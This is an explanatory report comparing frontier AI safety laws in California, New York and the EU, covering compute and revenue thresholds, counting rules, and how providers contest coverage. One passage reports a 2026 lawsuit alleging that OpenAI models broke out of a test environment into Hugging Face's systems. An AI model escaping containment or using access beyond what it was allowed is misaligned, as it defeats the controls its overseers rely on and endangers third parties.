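# Single-threshold frontier AI laws and the duties they trigger

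## The four laws and the terms they use

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models, not the many businesses that only use them. Four measures have set the pattern: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; SB 53, the narrower bill that California enacted a year later; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and Chapter V of the European Union's AI Act. Each sets a threshold on a measurable quantity, chiefly the amount of computation used to train a model. Above the main threshold, several duties apply at once. The developer must write down how it manages severe risks, publish or file a report on each new model, and tell the authorities about serious incidents.

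### Training compute

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer runs text through the model in small units called tokens, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition.

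For a language model in which every parameter takes part in every step, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

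The developer chooses both N and D before training begins and has to reserve the chips in advance, so it can know before the model exists whether the model will cross the threshold. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities at that stage, and a law that imposed duties only after test results would need another way to decide who has to run the tests. SB 53 applies to developers on the basis of planned computing power. Its definition of "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold, according to the analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

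Compute is also roughly correlated with ability. Research on scaling has found that a language model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, so the models trained with the most compute at any one time tend to be among the most capable. Most universities and small firms cannot afford training runs of this size, so the law does not reach them. But compute measures what went into a model, which is not enough to determine whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

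### Where each law stands

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Never law; governor's veto in September 2024 | None |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | In force | Duties: 2 August 2025; enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 |

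**SB 1047.** State senator Scott Wiener's bill was the most demanding of the American texts. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down completely before starting to train it, and to undergo an independent audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because of how it set its threshold. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025.

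**SB 53.** Wiener's second attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed that report and relied mainly on disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual audits among the provisions of his first bill that were left out. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments removed an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

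On 16 November 2026, California sued the frontier developer OpenAI over an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practice. These claims rest on general laws that apply to companies regardless of size or training compute, so a frontier statute is only one of the tools a state can use against a developer.

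**The RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The text she signed identified the companies it covered by how much they had spent on compute (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced all of that text with a new article close to SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. Much of the commentary from 2025, including the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states, therefore describes a version of RAISE that will never apply.

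The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's registration portal is already open and that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says that SB 315 adds independent audits.

**Chapter V of the EU AI Act.** Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Chapter V instead covers general-purpose models themselves and adds further duties for models with "systemic risk". Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as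 Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

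### Federal pre-emption

The main threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is pre-emption, the rule under the United States Constitution that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress has so far declined to use it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

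The Trump administration then tried other routes. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that neither the president nor the agency can cancel a state statute. The FTC's theory remains largely untested. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote its act before any court ruled on the suits against it by the Justice Department and the AI company xAI.

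Political pressure has had more effect than litigation, at least on a bill that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 used the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate after clearing a state House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

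Only a federal statute would clearly displace the state laws, and the proposals for one have been growing milder. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those subjects cover most of what SB 53 and RAISE require, but the word "new" may leave it unclear whether the bar applies to laws already enacted.

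On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed changing that ban into a minimum standard, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, but Trahan's party will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The dispute over the merits is about uniformity and speed. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one standard for all fifty states because inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replied that even a three-year freeze would be too long for a technology that changes this fast, though he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. There was still no comprehensive federal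 law when Keith (2026) reported the exchange in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. For now, SB 53 is still in force and RAISE on schedule.

### How single the threshold is

SB 1047 came closest to a pure single-threshold law. A model that exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold became a "covered model", and nearly all of the bill's duties depended on that status.

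SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act first use a compute threshold to define a frontier model and, from that, a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering such things as intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. New York also requires large developers to register, while California, according to the law firm Davis Polk, does not.

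News accounts often omit the duties that apply below the revenue threshold. The Paypers, for instance, presents RAISE as a law for companies above the threshold, whereas the National Law Review's breakdown assigns basic reports and incident reporting to frontier developers generally. The difference matters for a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which could train a model as large as any competitor's and owe only the lighter duties until its revenue passed the threshold.

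The EU also has two tiers, but both depend on the model. The lower tier covers all general-purpose models, whose providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The higher tier starts at much more compute, where the law presumes systemic risk and adds duties to address it.

"Single threshold" is therefore shorthand for one main compute threshold that triggers most of the duties. Compute beyond that threshold adds no duties, so a model with a hundred times the threshold compute triggers the same ones as a model that barely crosses it. Any extra caution for the larger model has to come from the developer's own assessment of it.

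### Safety cases and the developer's argument

Safety engineers call a thorough assessment of that kind a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator had to accept the operator's safety case before the installation could run.

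For an AI model, the top claim might be that offering the model through the company's own website does not materially raise the risk of a biological attack. One branch of the argument could rest on tests in which novices got no useful help from the model, and on reasons to think the testers drew out everything it could do. Another could rest on filters that block dangerous requests, and on the results of specialists' attempts to get past them. A critic can dispute a piece of evidence, or accept it and dispute the inference from it to the claim. The branch about filters would fail if the company released the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download, because users could remove the filters.

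None of the four laws requires a safety case by that name, but they all rely on parts of one. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe how it sets the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and how it judges whether its precautions are adequate. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of three listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the developer has to argue that its model is unlikely enough to cause harm on that scale.

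When reading any of these laws, it helps to separate whether the law applies to a given developer and model, how safe the model must be, and who decides whether the developer has done enough. A compute threshold is relevant only to whether the law applies. Neither crossing 10^26 operations nor publishing a safety framework establishes how safe a model is. A law can define its scope exactly and still leave the required level of safety almost entirely to the developer, or it can set a demanding level without assigning anyone to check that developers meet it.

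## How compute, cost and revenue lines are measured

Under all four laws, the developer is the first to determine whether a model exceeds a threshold, because it holds the records of its own training runs. Regulators usually find out only if the developer concludes that it does. The thresholds are exact numbers, but the totals compared with them are less exact because they depend on which computation counts, what an hour of chip time costs and whose revenue is included.

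### The thresholds in the legal texts

The table includes both versions of the RAISE Act because the 2026 amendment replaced the original thresholds. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

| Measure | What the threshold applies to | Compute | Money |
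|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A newly trained model | More than 10^26 operations | And more than $100 million at average cloud prices |
| SB 1047 | A fine-tuned version of a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning | And more than $10 million at average cloud prices |
| RAISE as first passed | A newly trained model | More than 10^26 operations | And more than $100 million in compute cost |
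| RAISE as first passed | A model distilled from one above those thresholds | None | More than $5 million in compute cost |
| RAISE as first passed | A developer of at least one such model | None | More than $100 million in total compute cost for such models |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | A frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | A large frontier developer | At least one frontier model | More than $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year |
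| EU AI Act | A model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, cumulative | None |

California's thresholds are in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's current thresholds are in the bill amending its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The amending bill copies California's definitions almost word for word.

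SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. Neither law would have covered a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations but cost $90 million. Under the original RAISE Act, a company was a large developer only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on covered models. Any company that had trained a covered model from scratch already met this test, because that model alone had to cost more than $100 million. A company that only distilled models could have produced nearly twenty, at a little over $5 million each, before it became a large developer.

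Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, by contrast, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but the provider may contest that presumption. The Commission can also change the threshold, though as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

SB 1047 appears to have had a gap for cheap fine-tuning. Many of its duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless they also combined it with other software. The drafters probably did not intend this gap, because fine-tuning on that budget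 can remove a model's safety training.

### Which computation counts

The most detailed counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

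Under the annex, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data) and later fine-tuning. If a provider merges the parameters of existing models, or starts training from another model's parameters, it adds the compute used to produce those parameters. Further development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, even after release, so a model can start below 10^25 and cross the threshold later.

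Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can add substantially to the compute count. Unless the data are publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate them, including any samples it later discarded. In the European Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the generation of all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the model in training, generating the 100 samples takes about 200 units of computation and training on the chosen 10 takes about 60, so a provider that counted only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

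Publishing the data would remove those 200 units from the count. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A provider close to the threshold could lower its total this way without changing the model.

Providers may also leave out:

- safety tests and other diagnostic work that does not improve the model;
- exploratory research that helps only through what the staff learn from it;
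- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers;
- the training of the parent model in distillation;
- repeated calculation of intermediate results to save memory.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act each have one sentence on how to count training compute. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples or auxiliary models, so it does not settle whether computing power used to generate training data counts. A developer could argue that generating data is neither a training run nor a modification. A regulator could answer that the developer used that computing power to train the model, which is the test in the main definition.

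The rules treat distillation differently. Suppose a company uses a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to teach a smaller one, which takes 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The smaller model is far below 10^26, so SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not treat it as a frontier model. In the EU, the company leaves out the parent's training compute but counts the compute used to generate the training data if it keeps that data private. The total stays under 10^25 unless generating the data takes more compute than training the smaller model. SB 1047 would not have covered the smaller model either, since it defined derivatives as copies of a covered model and a distilled model has new parameters.

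Only the original RAISE Act would have covered the smaller model. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training it would cost about $6.9 million, above the Act's $5 million threshold. New York dropped that coverage when it adopted California's definitions.

### Estimating the total

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware or from the design of the model. The European Commission accepts either method. The hardware formula is:

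C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is one chip's theoretical maximum operations per second, and U is the average share of that maximum the chips achieved. In C ≈ 6ND, N stands for the number of parameters instead. The Commission estimated the compute for one unnamed language model from 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a maximum of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and assumed they achieved half that rate. This gave about 6.5 × 10^23 operations, far below the threshold for systemic risk.

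The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision. Many chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to lower precision can train the same model in less time. This reduces the training bill without changing the operation count. Under a law with a cost threshold, that saving alone could take a model out of scope.

The second method uses the formula from the previous section, C ≈ 6ND. Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

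6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than two-fifths of the threshold for a frontier model in California and New York. A company could therefore release it with systemic-risk duties in the EU and no frontier duties under either state's law. A model of the same size would cross the EU threshold at about 4.1 trillion training tokens and the state threshold at about 41 trillion.

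The formula gives too high a figure for a mixture-of-experts model if the total number of parameters is used, because each token passes through only some of them. For very long inputs, it can give too low a figure because it leaves out the extra work of relating each token to all the others.

Small errors don't matter for the 405-billion-parameter model, but they can change the result for a model close to a threshold. The Commission lets providers use any method that, in their "best judgement", is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. With an estimate of 9 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 up to 10^25 is below the 10^25 threshold, but the true total could be above it and still be within the permitted error. The annex has no rule for whether such a model counts as above or below the threshold, though the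 provider must document its assumptions and keep tracking its compute during training.

### Pre-training plus reinforcement learning

Developers now often follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. SB 53 expressly counts the operations used in both stages. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. This is above the law's threshold of 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

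The developer's plans determine when the law starts to apply. A company that plans both pre-training and reinforcement learning from the start is a frontier developer as soon as training begins, because planned compute counts. A company that plans only the pre-training becomes one later, when it decides to add enough reinforcement learning to cross the threshold. An outsider who knew how much compute each stage used would still need the company's internal plans to tell which date applied.

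SB 1047 was less clear about the same model. Its 3 × 10^25 threshold for fine-tuning applied only to the fine-tuning of a model that was already covered, and this one, at 8 × 10^25 operations, was not. The model could therefore become a covered model only if all its training combined exceeded 10^26 operations.

The case for adding the stages together is that reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters as pre-training, and the bill referred to a model "trained using" a quantity of computing power without limiting that to one stage. But the bill also treated fine-tuning separately, defined a developer as someone who performs the "initial training" of a covered model, and calculated cost using prices at the start of training. A developer could therefore have argued that initial training ended at 8 × 10^25 operations.

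Timing made this worse because some of the bill's duties applied before training. A company that decided on extra reinforcement learning only after pre-training could not have met those duties on time unless it had anticipated the decision. SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty because its main reports are due when the developer releases a model.

Both American texts leave open how to count the compute used in reinforcement learning. The 3 × 10^25 operations in the example might consist of 2.2 × 10^25 for generating attempts and 0.8 × 10^25 for adjusting the parameters. A developer that counted only the adjustments would report a total of 8.8 × 10^25 and stay under the threshold. SB 53 refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which more naturally includes both parts, because the model learns from the attempts it generates.

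### Modifying another company's model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the EU's one-third rule, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission treats passing that threshold as an indication that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission intends to assess this case by case.

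The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. The number of operations needed to train on a fixed amount of new data is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A single absolute threshold would have been too easy to reach when modifying large models and too hard when modifying small ones.

For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company modifying the model does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the systemic-risk threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a quarter of the figure for this model. If the original model has no systemic risk, the substitute is a third of the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

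A company that crosses the one-third threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. For other general-purpose models, the company's documentation duties cover only the modification. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few companies to reach the threshold.

The one-third rule can let a model pass 10^25 without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.2 × 10^24. The total is 1.02 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company added only 27.5% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule. The first company's model is still below 10^25. The Commission could still find that the change was significant and treat the second company as a provider, or designate the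 model based on its capabilities.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no equivalent rule. Their definition of a frontier model includes the original training run, so a small amount of fine-tuning could push someone else's model over 10^26 operations. But their definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^26 even though neither company used that much on the model itself. The natural reading is that neither is a frontier developer, but no court has yet had to decide the point.

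### Falling prices and the cost threshold

SB 1047 added the cost of training to its compute threshold, and that cost depends on assumptions about hardware. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. Then 10^26 operations take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million, which puts the model above the $100 million threshold. The same run costs less than $100 million if the price is below about $1.44 an hour, and the law then doesn't cover the model. The table shows how a lower price raises the amount of computation a model needs to exceed both thresholds.

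| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute total that exceeds both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | Just over 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | Just over 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | More than 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | More than 2.9 × 10^26 |

If the hourly price of a chip falls 28%, from $2 to $1.44, a model that only just crosses 10^26 operations no longer exceeds SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. Faster chips have the same effect if their hourly price rises proportionally less than their speed. SB 1047 would also have raised the threshold each year in line with consumer prices, so inflation and cheaper computing would both have moved models out of its scope. SB 53 does not adjust its definition of a large developer for inflation, so inflation slowly brings more companies above its $500 million revenue threshold.

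One reason to exempt cheaper models was to avoid burdening academic researchers and start-ups, who might one day be able to afford 10^26 operations. Concern for both groups appears in the findings at the start of SB 1047. The cost threshold would have exempted them, but it would also have exempted a wealthy company that trained an equally capable model cheaply, even though a fall in chip prices does not make a model safer.

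The developer also had considerable room in choosing the price. SB 1047 valued a training run at average cloud prices when training began, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of those prices. A company that owned its chips would have had to estimate what renting them would have cost. Cloud prices vary with chip type, region and contract length, and the definition did not specify which prices to average. For the same run of 10^26 operations, one developer might reasonably have used long-term contracts at $1.40 an hour and another short-term rentals at $2, and only the second would have had a covered model.

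The result also depends on the assumed efficiency of the chips. If they achieve 50% of their maximum, as in the Commission's example, the run takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $112 million at $2 an hour. The break-even price rises to about $1.78 an hour. A developer would know its efficiency from its own records, but an outsider would have to guess both the price and the efficiency, and an error in either could reverse the result.

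### Whose revenue counts

The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act is easier to measure because companies already calculate revenue for tax and accounting, and revenue does not depend on the type of chip or on how a model learns. The figure is gross revenue from all business, so a laboratory with $20 million in sales counts as large if a retailer with $600 million in sales controls it.

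A developer's affiliates are the people or companies that control it, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. An investor's revenue therefore counts only if the investor has control. Neither California nor New York defined control in its law's list of terms, which could matter for a laboratory with a large minority shareholder that also supplies its chips and holds special voting rights. If that shareholder is a big cloud company and counts as having control, its revenue alone would put the laboratory over the threshold.

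The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. The delay gives the company time to prepare, but it also lets a fast-growing laboratory go for up to a year with only the lighter duties. Anyone can check a listed company's revenue in its published accounts, but the public may have only press reports for a private company.

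### What an outsider can check

An outsider can calculate training compute when a developer publishes both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. If the developer releases the model's weights, outsiders can easily count the parameters, but the developer may still keep the training data secret. Many developers of closed models publish neither number.

The other option is to estimate compute from hardware, but this can fail even with good information. Suppose an analyst knows that a company ran 50,000 H100 chips for 60 days. The chips would have performed about 7.7 × 10^25 operations at 30% of their maximum speed, and about 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%. The analyst would need to know how efficiently the chips ran to tell which side of the American threshold the model is on. The analyst also cannot tell from the number of chips how much of their time went to safety tests or failed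 experiments.

California's SB 53 does not require a developer's public report on a new model to include training compute. New York's amending bill requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement that covers names, addresses, ownership and contacts. That statement does not have to include training compute either, although the state office that receives it can require further information. A company that concludes it is below the threshold has no duty to produce either document or to show anyone how it reached that conclusion. SB 1047's annual audit requirement had the same limit, since it applied only to developers of covered models.

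The EU gives its regulator more information. Providers must estimate their compute before the main training run starts and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used. Providers send it to the Commission's AI Office through a confidential platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so the public does not see the calculation.

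According to the European Commission, the AI Office can ask for the technical documentation of models below 10^25, which includes the compute used in training, so it can check a provider's claim to be under the threshold. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from keeping that documentation, but only if the model has no systemic risk. For an open model close to 10^25, the exemption depends on the same calculation that the AI Office would want to check.

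SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the law's definitions, to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model or company is covered. The department must also aim for definitions that are simpler to apply and that let companies know earlier whether they are covered. A revenue threshold is simple to apply, while counting planned compute lets companies know early. The most direct way to make coverage verifiable would be to require developers to publish their training compute and how they counted it, including for models just below the threshold.

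## How a developer can argue that the law does not apply

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set a conclusive compute threshold at 10^26 operations, so a developer whose model is above it owes the duties whatever the model can do. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption. A compute total above it is evidence that the model is among the most capable, and the developer may offer better evidence that it isn't. The Act also lets the European Commission bring in models below the threshold.

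### What the EU presumes

The EU presumption is that a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as easier development of biological weapons or loss of control over autonomous models.

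The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so some developers can first argue that their model is not general-purpose. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. It makes an exception for models that do only a narrow set of tasks. Its examples are a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, and others that only play chess or model the weather. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would therefore be outside Chapter V, and its developer would not need to rebut the presumption.

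### Contesting the presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider may argue against the classification "with its notification", the notice it must give within two weeks that a model has met or will meet the threshold. This notice can be due before training starts, so the provider often has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet.

The Commission accepts actual or predicted scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. To predict a score, a provider can train several small models of the same design, plot their results against compute and extend the curve to the planned size. If the predicted score is 60% on a test where the best existing models score 90%, the provider has some evidence that its model will not be among the most advanced. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of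 tools.

This kind of forecast is weakest for abilities that small models lack entirely, because the curve cannot be used to predict when they will appear. The law firm DLA Piper notes that it can be difficult to show that such emergent properties have not appeared and will not appear.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models at the time of notification. For example, a provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations has a poor case if the most advanced models used 2 × 10^25, because its model used more than half as much compute. It has a much better case if they used 5 × 10^26, because its model used only about 2% as much. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, rebuttals should get easier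 for models just above it as the most advanced models use more compute.

A provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities. The Commission rules out the most obvious argument, that the provider's safeguards remove the risk. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can use the same safeguards to show that it is meeting this duty. This rule makes sense because if a filter on dangerous requests took a model out of scope, Chapter V would no longer require the provider to keep the filter working.

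The line between a capability and a safeguard is less clear when a provider changes the training data. It might remove virology papers, for example, so that the model never learns how to alter a virus. The Commission asks for details of data curation as evidence about capabilities, but it could also treat the removal as a safeguard. The provider would probably lose the argument either way if its model matched the leading models at most other tasks, because Article 51 concerns the model's capabilities in general.

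### The decision and its effects

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The final decision must give reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it. The duties apply while the decision is pending.

Filing an argument does not postpone a provider's systemic-risk duties. If training passes 10^25 operations on 1 June and the Commission accepts the provider's arguments on 1 September, the duties still apply for those three months. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue without a break. Contesting the presumption therefore saves the provider little work in the first months.

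A provider whose argument succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the provider learns that the decision was based on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, if a company succeeds by forecasting weak test results and the finished model does much better, it must notify the Commission, which can reverse the decision.

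### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, and WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists most of them. They cover:

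- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute;
- the kinds of input and output;
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability;
- the model's reach in the EU market;
- the number of users.

The Act's explanatory text, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion settles the matter. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for AI agents that act through other software.

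The distilled model in the previous section took 5 × 10^24 operations to train on the output of a much larger model. It would look modest by both parameter count and compute, so the Commission would have to rely mainly on test results to designate it. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, but for now only compute triggers the duty to notify, so the Commission might also have trouble finding such a model.

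A provider can ask for reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. A provider that failed to rebut the presumption has no equivalent right, even if newer models later far surpass its own.

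| | Presumption above 10^25 | Designation under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The provider | The Commission |
| When the duties start | When the model meets the threshold | When the Commission informs the provider |
| How the provider gets out | Arguments filed with the notification | Request for reassessment after six months |

A provider that hides a model above the threshold gains nothing from this difference in timing. The Commission can still designate the model, the duties apply from the day the model met the threshold, and the provider may face a fine for failing to notify.

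### Whether anyone has used these procedures

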